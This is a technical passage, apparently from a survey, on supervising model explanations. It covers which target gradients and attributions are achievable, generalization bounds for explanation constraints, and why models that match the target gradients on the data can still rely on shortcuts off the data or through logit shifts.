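A supervisor can easily write down a target gradient that no model can have. Suppose $x_1$ is the darkness of a skin lesion and $x_2$ is the sharpness of the photograph. The supervisor wants darkness to count for more in sharper photographs, but doesn't want the model to respond to sharpness itself. The natural target gradient is $(x_2, 0)$.

No function can have these slopes, because they imply two different rises in output between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. If darkness increases first, the output doesn't change because sharpness is still zero, and increasing sharpness afterwards adds nothing, so the total rise is 0. If sharpness increases first, the output again doesn't change, but darkness then has a slope of 1, so the total rise is 1.

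There is a quicker test that uses second derivatives. Differentiating a smooth function by $x_1$ and then $x_2$ gives the same result as differentiating in the opposite order. Here the derivative of the first component, $x_2$, with respect to $x_2$ is 1, while the derivative of the second component, 0, with respect to $x_1$ is 0. As *Gradient Networks* (2024) and others state the general rule, a differentiable field $V$ defined for all inputs is the gradient of some function exactly when

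$$\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial V_j}{\partial x_i} \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

When $V$ passes this test, integrating along the line from the origin gives a function with the right gradient, $h(x) = \int_0^1 V(tx) \cdot x\, dt$. The test is not enough on a region with a hole. The field $(-x_2, x_1)/(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ passes everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined, yet one trip around the origin would raise the output by $2\pi$.

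Rescaling can turn an achievable target into an impossible one. In *Drifting Fields are not Conservative*, Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) studied a recent kind of generative model that learns by moving its samples along a designed vector field. They found that the field is generally not the gradient of any function, and traced this to a normalizing factor that varies from place to place. The same can happen to target explanations. The field $(x_2, x_1)$ is the gradient of $x_1x_2$, but if a supervisor scales every target to length 1, the cross-derivatives no longer agree. Scaling the model's gradients in the same way before comparing them makes the target achievable again, but one label is then no longer enough to distinguish $x_1x_2$ from its double or its exponential, because their gradients all have the same direction.

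Training may not reveal that a target is impossible. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the target outputs come from a smooth function and the target gradients are not that function's gradients, every smooth model misses at least one of the two targets at some input by at least a fixed amount. They also prove that a ReLU network can match any outputs and any gradients at finitely many inputs. A network could therefore meet the target $(x_2, 0)$ at every annotated photograph, but would have to violate it at other inputs.

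### Complete attributions known everywhere

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define the baseline value for both as the average output over a baseline distribution, which is usually a single input for Integrated Gradients and the training data for SHAP. Writing $h_0$ for this value and $\phi_i(x)$ for the scores,

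$$h(x) = h_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x).$$

If the supervisor supplies $h_0$ and every score at every input, this formula gives the output at every input, whatever the model class. This result has limited use, because a supervisor who could add up those scores would already have the right output for every possible input and would not need explanations to choose a model.

Masks don't supply the sum, but zeros at every input still have a strong effect. Take Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The score of $x_2$ at the scaled input $sx$ is

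$$x_2 \int_0^s \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_2}(\beta x)\, d\beta.$$

If this is zero for every $s$, its derivative with respect to $s$ is also zero, so the slope in $x_2$ is zero all along the line from the baseline. Since this holds for every such line, a smooth model must ignore $x_2$. With labels along the whole diagonal, the model is again $x_1$.

Shapley values lead to the same conclusion when absent features take the value zero. The score of $x_2$ is then half of

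$$[h(0, x_2) - h(0, 0)] + [h(x_1, x_2) - h(x_1, 0)].$$

At $x_1 = 0$ the two brackets are equal, so a score of zero makes both zero. The first bracket doesn't involve $x_1$, so it is always zero, which forces the second to be zero too.

Targets for complete attributions can also be impossible to match. Suppose the supervisor of the skin-lesion model asks for Integrated Gradients scores of $(x_1x_2, 0)$. These scores sum to $x_1x_2$, so the model must be $x_1x_2$ plus a constant. But for that model, Integrated Gradients gives each feature $x_1x_2/2$. Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same result, so neither method can assign all the credit to darkness.

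### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

$$h(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The curves can have any shape, but the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values recover these curves. They use the *interventional* version of SHAP, which fills in absent features with values drawn from the data regardless of the features that are present. When feature $i$ arrives, its actual value replaces a random one, and the average output changes by

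$$\phi_i(x) = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

Because the features don't interact, this change is the same whichever features were added earlier, so averaging over the orders doesn't alter it. Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result on a trained additive model using Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

Each score depends on only one feature's value, so targets don't have to cover every combination of values. Five features with ten values each make 100,000 possible inputs, but ten inputs are enough if every value of every feature appears among them. The scores at those inputs determine all five curves up to constants, and one label determines the overall level.

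In the two-feature example, labels alone do not fix an additive model, because the functions $x_1$ and $x_1 - \sin x_1 + \sin x_2$ agree whenever the features are equal. A target of zero for $x_2$ makes $f_2$ constant over the values in the data, and fitting the labels then makes the output $x_1$ for all combinations of those values. Targets on the data line are enough to determine the output away from it here because additive models have no interactions between features.

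This depends on using the interventional version. Recovery with the conditional version requires the features to be independent, so it fails when two features are always equal.

When features interact, Shapley values split the interaction evenly among them. With absent features set to zero, the scores for the model $x_1 + x_1x_2$ are $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ for the first feature and $x_1x_2/2$ for the second. Bordt and von Luxburg introduce *n-Shapley values*, which also score groups of up to $n$ features. For $n = 2$, the same model's scores are $x_1$ for the first feature, 0 for the second and $x_1x_2$ for the pair. They prove that order-$n$ scores recover any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features.

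Higher orders cost more. With 20 features, there are 210 scores per input at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3, and the inputs must cover every combination of values within each group. The scores also depend on the value given to absent features, since a function with interactions has more than one decomposition. With absent features set to 0, the product $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction. With absent features set to 1, it becomes

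$$1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1),$$

which gives each feature a score of its own as well.

### Conditions for an exact answer

All these results require either a restricted class or targets that cover all the inputs. In a linear class, the gradient at one input holds at every input, and in an additive class, a feature's score at one input holds wherever that feature has the same value. Without such a restriction, the targets have to cover all the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods identify a linear model, but that Integrated Gradients and SHAP fail to do this in richer classes when the attributions are known at only one input.

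The targets must also be exact. If the supervisor of the two-feature model requires only that $w_2$ lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, then $w_1$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Exact targets may be hard to estimate from samples. In a test with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could reliably detect an interaction among seven features but could not measure it precisely.

Finally, at least one model in the class must satisfy both the labels and the explanation targets. No linear model, for example, has the gradient $(2x_1, 0)$, which is the gradient of $x_1^2$. In the two-feature example, masking both features forces the output to be constant, which contradicts the labels 0 and 1. Conflicts between real explanations and labels can be harder to spot, and Pukdee and colleagues allow for targets that even the best classifier in the class violates.

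## How far approximate constraints narrow the choice of model

In practice, supervisors know only roughly what an explanation should look like, and they provide targets for only some inputs, so many models can meet the constraints. The value of the constraints depends on how much they shrink the set of possible models and whether that set still includes a good one. Pukdee and colleagues study both questions with statistical learning theory, which relates a model's training error to its error on new data.

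### Measuring the remaining class

They begin with an *explanation loss* $\phi(h, x)$, which is never negative and equals zero when model $h$ satisfies the constraint at input $x$. It could be 1 for every violation, or it could be the distance between the model's gradient and the target. Averaging it over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives $\phi(h, \mathcal{D})$. The remaining models are those whose average is at most a tolerance $\tau$:

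$$\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau} = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \phi(h, \mathcal{D}) \le \tau\}.$$

In the two-feature example, if the loss is $|w_2|$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this class contains the linear models whose shortcut weight lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

Both the original class and the smaller one usually contain infinitely many models, so counting can't compare them. Pukdee and colleagues use *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Take $n$ inputs and flip a coin for each to choose a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Then find the model whose outputs agree best with these labels. The complexity is its average agreement over many draws of inputs and labels:

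$$R_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

A class with only one model has complexity zero, because the model's agreements and disagreements with the coin flips cancel on average. A class of classifiers with outputs $\pm 1$ that can produce any labels on $n$ inputs has complexity 1. A class with low complexity can't fit noise well, and as *Everywhere Learning* (2026) explains, this limits the gap between training error and true error for every model in the class.

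### The generalization bound

Suppose the training data include $n$ labeled examples and $k$ inputs with explanation targets. Let $h$ be the classifier with the fewest training errors among those whose average explanation loss on the $k$ inputs is at most $\tau$. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau - \varepsilon_k}) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau + \varepsilon_k}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

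Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the error rate on new data, $h^*_t$ is the best classifier in the class with tolerance $t$, and $\varepsilon_k$ accounts for checking the explanations on only $k$ inputs.

The standard bound for training on labels alone has the same form, but uses the best classifier in the whole class $\mathcal{H}$ and the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$. An explanation constraint lowers the complexity term because a smaller class can fit less noise. It can also raise the first term, because the best classifier may violate the constraint. A looser tolerance excludes fewer good models but lets the class fit more noise.

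The earlier regression example with $y = x_1 + 0.5x_2$ shows this trade-off. Suppose the two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the labels have random noise of variance 25, and the weights are fitted by least squares. A mask that wrongly forces $w_2 = 0$ adds 0.25 to the expected squared error regardless of the number of labels, but leaves one fewer weight to estimate. With 50 labels, the mask lowers the expected error beyond the noise from 1.06 to 0.78. With 400 labels, the mask raises this error from 0.13 to 0.31.

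Pukdee and colleagues define the "goodness" of a constraint as the reduction in complexity minus any increase in the best achievable error. The reduction in complexity approaches zero as the number of labels grows, so with unlimited labels a constraint can't improve accuracy on data like the training data.

Hong and colleagues prove related results for masks on images. If a mask restricts the model to part of an object, the best achievable error can't fall, and it rises if the excluded part carries further information about the label. They also show that if changing the background moves each predicted probability by at most $\epsilon$, the cross-entropy changes by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. A model that ignores the background therefore performs equally well when the background changes.

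Pukdee and colleagues' bound does not capture this benefit, because it applies to error on the training distribution. In the two-feature example, all the models that fit the labels agree on the data, so the Rademacher complexity of this set of models is zero with or without a mask on $x_2$. The mask still determines the output at the off-data input $(1, 0)$.

### From annotated inputs to new ones

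The allowance for checking only $k$ inputs is

$$\varepsilon_k = 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ contains the explanation loss of each model as a function of the input. Suppose the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\delta = 0.05$. The square-root term is then 0.33 for 20 annotated inputs and 0.12 for 150, and it takes almost 900 to bring it down to 0.05. A model could satisfy all 20 constraints and still violate the constraint on a third of new inputs without contradicting the bound. The term $2R_k(\mathcal{G})$ adds to this, and it is larger for flexible classes, whose models can match the targets on the annotated inputs and behave differently elsewhere.

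The bound also has no comparison model when $\tau$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_k$, because explanation loss cannot be negative. Pukdee and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for the case where some model in the class has zero error and zero explanation loss. In that case, any model that fits all the labels and targets in the sample has an error bound that depends on the complexity of $\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\varepsilon_k}$.

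These guarantees also require the targets to follow some pattern. If knowing the target at one input doesn't help predict the target at another, it isn't clear what it would mean to satisfy the constraint at a new input. Some constraints have a simple rule, such as keeping every score within a fixed range, and can be checked on unlabeled data. Background masks for handwritten digits have no such rule. For these, Pukdee and colleagues assume that a learnable class of functions, such as small neural networks, can approximate the explanation loss. A richer class requires more annotated inputs.

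Some constraints carry over to new inputs much more easily than others. For a linear model, the loss on a fixed target gradient is the same at every input. By contrast, if the constraint is to agree with a noisy classifier, the complexity of $\mathcal{G}$ is half that of the original class. Learning to satisfy this constraint takes about as many inputs as learning from labels, but doesn't require the true labels.

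### Linear models

To find out how much a gradient constraint reduces complexity, Pukdee and colleagues first consider linear models without an intercept whose weight vectors have length at most $B$. The inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the standard complexity bound is $B/\sqrt{n}$. If the gradient must point within an angle $\tau$ of a target direction, the bound becomes

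$$R_n(\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau}) \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

erf is the error function, and $p$ is approximately the probability that a random direction lies within $\tau$ of perpendicular to the target.

With 1,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, $\sin\tau$ is 0.0998 and $p$ is 0.998. The factor in parentheses is then 0.10, so the constraint cuts the complexity bound to about a tenth. Getting the same reduction from labels alone would take about 100 times as many labels, because the standard bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constraint does not reduce the last term of the generalization bound, so the total error bound falls by less.

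The size of the reduction depends on the angle between the target and the weight vector that best fits random labels, which points along $v = \sum_i \sigma_i x_i$. In 1,000 dimensions, $v$ is almost always nearly perpendicular to the target. A weight vector within 0.1 radian of the target can tilt toward $v$ by at most 0.1 radian, so it achieves about a tenth of the fit. In 10 dimensions, $v$ is often far from perpendicular and the factor is 0.40. If the inputs lie mostly along the target direction, $v$ does too, and the constraint only halves the complexity on average.

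The formula is loose for very tight constraints. In 1,000 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.01 radian gives a factor of 0.38, which is larger than the factor for 0.1 radian. The tighter class lies inside the looser one, so its complexity is also at most a tenth of the standard bound. Even an exact direction constraint leaves the length of the weight vector free, unlike an exact gradient constraint.

### Two-layer networks

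Pukdee and colleagues also study the kind of one-hidden-layer ReLU network that Milli and colleagues reconstructed from gradient explanations. Each of the $m$ hidden units switches on at the boundary $u_j \cdot x = 0$, where $u_j$ has length 1, and the absolute values of the output weights $w_j$ sum to at most $B$. The target is the gradient of another network of this form, and the model's gradient must be within distance $\tau$ of it at almost every input. If the root-mean-square length of the inputs is at most $C$, the complexity is at most $3\tau mC/\sqrt n$, compared with the standard bound of $2BC/\sqrt n$.

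The new bound is lower than the standard one when $\tau < 2B/(3m)$. For $B = 10$ and $m = 100$, this threshold is about 0.067, which is two-thirds of the largest possible average output weight. At $\tau = 0.01$, the new bound is 15% of the standard one.

A network with one hidden unit illustrates the gradient constraint. Its gradient is $wu$ where the unit is active and zero elsewhere. If the model's unit and the target's unit switch on at different boundaries, some inputs activate only the model's unit and others activate only the target's. The gradients differ by $|w|$ on the first set of inputs and by $|w'|$ on the second, where $w'$ is the target's weight, so neither $|w|$ nor $|w'|$ can exceed $\tau$. If the units have the same boundary and are active on the same side, the gradients differ by $|w - w'|$, so the weights must be within $\tau$ of each other. Thus if $|w'|$ is larger than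 $\tau$, the model has to copy the target's boundary and nearly match its weight.

For larger networks, the proof isolates each unit with inputs that activate only that unit. Such inputs may not exist if the units' directions are linearly dependent. For example, a network can compute $x_1 + x_2$ with a pair of opposite-facing units along each axis, or with a single pair along the diagonal. The two networks have identical gradients, but their activation boundaries differ and no unit has a small weight. Pukdee and colleagues therefore assume that the input has many more features than the network has hidden units, and that the data include every combination of active units. If the model and target each have 100 units, there can be $2^{200}$ combinations, far too many for annotators to check.

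A simpler argument shows that gradient constraints can help well above the threshold of 0.067. Both networks output zero at the origin. If their gradients differ by at most $\tau$ everywhere, we can integrate along the line from the origin to $x$ to show that their outputs at $x$ differ by at most $\tau\lVert x\rVert$. The complexity is therefore at most $\tau C$, however many hidden units there are. With 1,000 labels, $B = 10$, $m = 100$ and $\tau = 0.067$, the standard bound and the bound of $3\tau mC/\sqrt n$ are both about $0.63C$, while the bound of $\tau C$ is $0.067C$. For $m = 100$, the bound of $3\tau mC/\sqrt n$ is lower than $\tau C$ only with more than 90,000 labels.

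### A two-step training method

In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, computing the gradient of the explanation loss took 2.5 times as long as computing that of the prediction loss. They propose a method that separates the two objectives and makes use of unlabeled data. It starts with a model trained on labels alone and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train a teacher network to match the current model's outputs on unlabeled inputs, with a penalty if its average explanation loss on the annotated inputs exceeds $\tau$.
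2. Train a new model on the labeled examples and on the teacher's outputs for the unlabeled inputs.

The teacher step approximates a projection, which would find the closest model that satisfies the constraints. Because this step only penalizes violations, the teacher may not fully satisfy them. Only the teacher's training requires explanation gradients, which take a lot of compute, and the teacher can be smaller than the target network. In one test with a target network of 100 hidden units, teachers with 6 or 8 units worked well, while those with 2 or 4 did much worse.

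The main synthetic experiment used 100 input features and a randomly generated target network with 10 hidden units. The training data included 1,000 unlabeled inputs and the target's exact gradients at 20 inputs. Pukdee and colleagues compared their two-step method with training on labels alone, training on labels with a simple explanation penalty, and *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled data. The two-step method had the lowest error when labels were scarce. With enough labels, self-training did just as well without explanations, so some of the benefit probably came from the unlabeled data. The two-step method also beat a combination of the explanation penalty and one round of self-training, especially with few labels.

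On new inputs, the two-step method produced gradients closer to the target's than the other methods. The simple penalty generalized less well from the 20 annotated inputs. Pukdee and colleagues measured the average distance between gradients, so their results don't show how often a constraint held on new inputs.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect targets. With very noisy gradients, the simple penalty performed poorly, while the two-step method still beat self-training when labels were scarce. Targets taken from a noisy classifier's outputs helped with few labels but not with more, and sometimes made the simple penalty worse than training on labels alone. The trade-off predicts this pattern. The two-step method's advantage shrank as the number of input features grew, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of modeling high-dimensional data and matching gradients with more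 components.

In the real-world tests, models classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. The explanation targets came from a rule of thumb, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. An approximate gradient of that rule indicated which features should matter. There were 150 inputs with explanation targets and 500 unlabeled inputs. The two-step method had higher average accuracy over 40 runs than the other methods for most of the label counts tested.

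### When more explanation does not help

A smaller upper bound on complexity doesn't guarantee lower error. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) calculates the error of networks whose hidden layer stays random while training adjusts only the output weights. For these networks, adding gradient targets to the loss does not always improve performance on new data, even when the targets contain no noise.

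In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure how much training on written reasoning steps can reduce the number of labeled examples needed. Standard training needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reach error $\varepsilon$. Supervising the reasoning steps replaces $\varepsilon$ in this ratio with a quantity that depends on how often a model that gives wrong answers also gives different steps. If every model with more than 1% wrong answers differs from the correct one, in its steps or its answer, on at least half of all inputs, this quantity is at least $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$, and training needs about 70 times fewer examples. But if the class of candidate models includes some that reproduce the steps perfectly and still give wrong answers 1% of the time, the quantity is about 0.01 and the advantage disappears.

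Rademacher complexity can also show when an explanation does not help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, suppose that someone knows a model's output at one input and then receives an explanation of that output. They call the explanation *informative* if it lowers the complexity of the class of models that are still possible. For decision trees of depth 3, a gradient of zero excludes only trees with a boundary exactly at that input, and the complexity stays the same.

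For linear models, the gradient at one input is informative. Günther and colleagues prove that it becomes uninformative if the class also includes every differentiable function within some distance of a linear one, however small that distance is. This is because a tiny wiggle near the input can give the function any slope there. Gradients become informative again if the class limits both their size and how quickly they can change.

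## Why models with the same gradients on the data can still differ

In a flexible model class, determining a model exactly requires explanation targets at inputs outside the data. Supervisors rarely have these because annotators mark existing scans and photographs. Suppose a supervisor gives perfect labels and gradients at every input the data distribution can produce, and nowhere else. In the two-feature example, these inputs are the points $(t, t)$, with label $t$. The target gradient is $(1, 0)$ because the output should depend on the core feature $x_1$ and not on the shortcut $x_2$.

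For any number $c$, consider the model

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

whose gradient is

$$\nabla f_c(x) = \big(1 + 2c(x_1 - x_2),\; -2c(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

When the two features are equal, the terms containing $c$ vanish, so the output is $x_1$ and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Every model in the family therefore matches every label and gradient target exactly. At the off-data input $(1, 0)$, the correct output is 1, and the model outputs $1 + c$. With $c = -1$ it outputs 0, the same as a model that relies entirely on the shortcut.

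Training doesn't correct $c$ either. Suppose gradient descent adjusts $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ in $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c(x_1 - x_2)^2$. On the data, the output is $(w_1 + w_2)t$ and the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Neither depends on $c$. The weights $(w_1, w_2)$ move to $(1, 0)$, but $c$ keeps its starting value unless something else, such as weight decay, changes it.

One off-data target would be enough for this family. At $(1, 0)$ the slope in $x_2$ is $-2c$, so masking $x_2$ there forces $c = 0$. But the family has only one unknown. Among all smooth functions, those that meet the labels and gradients on the data are exactly the functions

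$$x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2\, q(x_1, x_2),$$

where $q$ can be any smooth function. A target at one more input restricts $q$ only at that input.

### What a gradient leaves out

Ross and colleagues describe the input gradient as a "first-order description" of the model's behavior near an input. It gives the best linear approximation there, which gets worse with distance. With $c = -1$, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 from a point on the data line raises the output by 0.0099, close to the linear approximation of 0.01. Raising $x_1$ by 1 doesn't raise the output, although the linear approximation gives an increase of 1.

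Adding targets for higher derivatives, up to any fixed order, still leaves the model underdetermined. The second derivative of $f_c$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2c$, so a target of zero curvature would remove the quadratic term, but not a term $c(x_1 - x_2)^3$, whose first and second derivatives are all zero on the data. A target for third derivatives would still leave a fourth-power term, and so on.

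Even correct gradients in a whole strip around the data are not enough. A small ReLU network can compute

$$h(x) = x_1 - \max(x_1 - x_2 - 0.1,\, 0) + \max(x_2 - x_1 - 0.1,\, 0).$$

Where the features differ by less than 0.1, both maximum terms are zero and the model outputs $x_1$. Where they differ by more, the $x_1$ terms cancel and the output is $x_2 + 0.1$ or $x_2 - 0.1$. The model therefore uses the core feature near the data and the shortcut everywhere else. It returns 0.1 at $(1, 0)$ and 0.9 at $(0, 1)$.

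Czarnecki and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can approximate a function and its gradient together, so a large enough network can come close to any member of the quadratic family. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that an idealized form of gradient descent can exactly fit any outputs and directional derivatives at the training inputs, provided that the two-layer ReLU network being trained is wide enough and the inputs are far enough apart. An explanation loss of zero on the annotated inputs is therefore weak evidence about what a wide network does elsewhere.

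Günther and colleagues' wiggle argument, which showed that the gradient at one input is uninformative for nearly linear functions, also applies to the class of all differentiable functions. They prove the same result for polynomials of unlimited degree, which is more surprising because a polynomial can't be changed in one place without changing everywhere. For any random labels, some polynomial fits them and has the required gradient. Ruling out such functions requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the model can curve, which would also restrict $c$.

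Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a trained network in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a three-layer network to classify points in a plane and penalized its gradient in the vertical direction, because it was supposed to ignore the vertical coordinate. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at all the training points but curved overall, so the predicted class still depended on the vertical coordinate. Larger image experiments are consistent with this, although they can't isolate the cause. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, losses on attributions raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

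### Gradients along the data and away from it

Labels alone determine part of the gradient. In the two-feature data, both features rise together and the label rises at the same rate, so the two slopes of any differentiable model that fits the labels add up to 1. The labels don't determine how that total is split between the features.

To see this, split a gradient $(a, b)$ into a part that points along the data line and a part at right angles to it:

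$$(a, b) = \frac{a + b}{2}(1, 1) + \frac{a - b}{2}(1, -1).$$

The *on-data* part is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for every model that fits the labels. The *off-data* part is $(0.5, -0.5)$ for the model $x_1$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for the model $x_2$. So on the data, only the off-data part of the gradient distinguishes a model that relies on the core feature from one that relies on the shortcut.

The labels thus already determine the on-data part of a full gradient target. Specifying that part is redundant if it agrees with the labels, and if it disagrees, no model can match both the labels and the target. For example, a target of $(1, 1)$ would require the output to rise twice as fast as the labels do.

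The same split applies to data with many features. Researchers often assume that natural images lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. The directions along the surface at a given image form the *tangent space* there. The on-data gradient lies in this space, and the off-data gradient is perpendicular to it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note that the data distribution determines a unique best classifier on the surface but none away from it, where no class has any images.

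| Property of a smooth model | With exact labels everywhere on the data | With exact labels and gradients everywhere on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the data | Fixed | Fixed |
| On-data gradient | Fixed | Fixed |
| Off-data gradient at the data | Open | Fixed |
| Output away from the data | Open | Open |

When labels constrain a model's outputs only approximately, they don't determine its gradients even on the data. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this by adding a ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to a model's loss. Adding the same ripple to a model's output, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by up to 10.

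Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a network's gradient lies along the surface that contains the data. To have a known surface, they produced handwritten digits with a generator that turns 10 numbers into an image of 1,024 pixels. They then computed the tangent space at each image and divided the length of the gradient's part in that space by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio would be about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$ for a random vector. It averaged only 0.31 for an ordinary network that classified more than 99% of test images correctly. When the ratio is 0.31, the part of the gradient pointing off the surface is 0.95 times as long as the whole, so the gradient consists mostly of slopes that the labels don't determine.

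Better accuracy doesn't necessarily bring gradients closer to the data. When Bordt and colleagues scored how closely a network's gradients aligned with the data, the score rose quickly early in training and then fell as the network fit the labels more closely. They also prove that a classifier can label every test point correctly while more than 49% of its gradients lie entirely along the data and more than 49% point entirely off it.

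Bordt and colleagues argue that a good explanation should lie along the data, because off-data changes produce unnatural images that people struggle to interpret. In their user study, participants judged the on-data part of an attribution to be the more structured part in 580 of 600 comparisons. But this criterion can't identify the core feature. In the two-feature example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both score 0.71. The only gradient that fits the labels and scores 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which relies equally on the core feature and the shortcut. Bordt and colleagues present alignment with the data as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

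### Two separate gaps

Models with the same outputs on the data can have different gradients, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved more generally that models that agree on all the data can have very different explanations. This is also common among trained models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that attributions disagreed substantially in 35.4% of pairs with the same predictions.

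Explanations on the data also leave behavior open. All the models $f_c$ have the same gradients on the data, but their outputs differ elsewhere.

Explanation supervision is useful only because a model's behavior on the data doesn't determine its explanations. If labels determined explanations, target explanations would add nothing. But explanations don't fully determine behavior either, which limits what supervision can achieve. Even models that match every target gradient on the data can behave differently.

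### Shifting a classifier's scores

Classifiers have another source of freedom, which can change an explanation without changing a prediction at any input, on or off the data. A typical classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, often called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function $g(x)$ to every score. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the prediction loss stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

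Suppose a two-class model has scores $z_1 = x_2$ and $z_2 = 0$. Its predictions depend only on the shortcut, and the gradient of $z_1$ is $(0, 1)$. The supervisor wants that gradient to be $(1, 0)$. Adding $g = x_1 - x_2$ to both scores gives

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The gradient of $z_1$ now matches the target at every input, but the difference between the scores is still $x_2$, so the predictions depend only on the shortcut. No number of targets for $z_1$ would expose this shift, unlike a wrong $c$ in the quadratic family, which off-data targets would expose.

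A large penalty weight $\lambda$ doesn't help either. Usually, the optimizer has to balance the explanation loss against the prediction loss. Here it can reduce the explanation loss to zero without affecting the prediction loss, so the predictions need not change, however large $\lambda$ is.

The change can be a simple adjustment to the final layer. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes this for class activation maps, which are heatmaps made from weighted sums of a network's internal feature maps. Adding the same constant to every class's weight for one feature map leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that map more prominent in the heatmap.

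Masking $x_2$ in the scores of all the classes prevents the shift from hiding a shortcut. If no score responds to $x_2$ at an input, the differences between scores can't respond to it there either. In the example, the shifted $z_2$ has a slope of $-1$ in $x_2$, so it would violate the mask. But many explanation methods use only the score of the class being explained.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why score gradients in ordinary networks look sensible if they could be almost anything. They suggest that the scores also form a rough model of how the images in each class are distributed, and that the gradients reflect this. When they trained networks to improve this implicit model, the gradients became better at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy. Training the networks to worsen it had the opposite effect. Ordinary training may therefore produce useful score gradients.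 But this gives little reason to trust the gradients once they are trained to match a target, because any change that brings them closer to the target lowers the loss.

### Which output to differentiate

Gradients of probabilities avoid the problem, since a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the algebra, which one can write as

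$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

A shift adds $\nabla g$ to the first term in parentheses. It also adds $\nabla g$ to the sum, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the two changes cancel. They also cancel in the gradient of $\log p_k$, which is just the expression in parentheses. In a difference between two scores, $z_1 - z_2$, the added function cancels directly.

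These choices are not equally good at detecting a shortcut. Take the two-class model above, in which $z_1 - z_2 = x_2$, and let $p$ be the probability of class 1. The slope in $x_2$ is as follows:

| Output that the supervisor differentiates | Slope when $p = 0.5$ | Slope when $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score $z_1$ alone | Anything, depending on the shift | Anything, depending on the shift |
| Probability $p_1$ | 0.25 | 0.001 |
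| Log-probability $\log p_1$ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Sum $\log p_1 + \log p_2$ | 0 | −0.998 |
| Score difference $z_1 - z_2$ | 1 | 1 |

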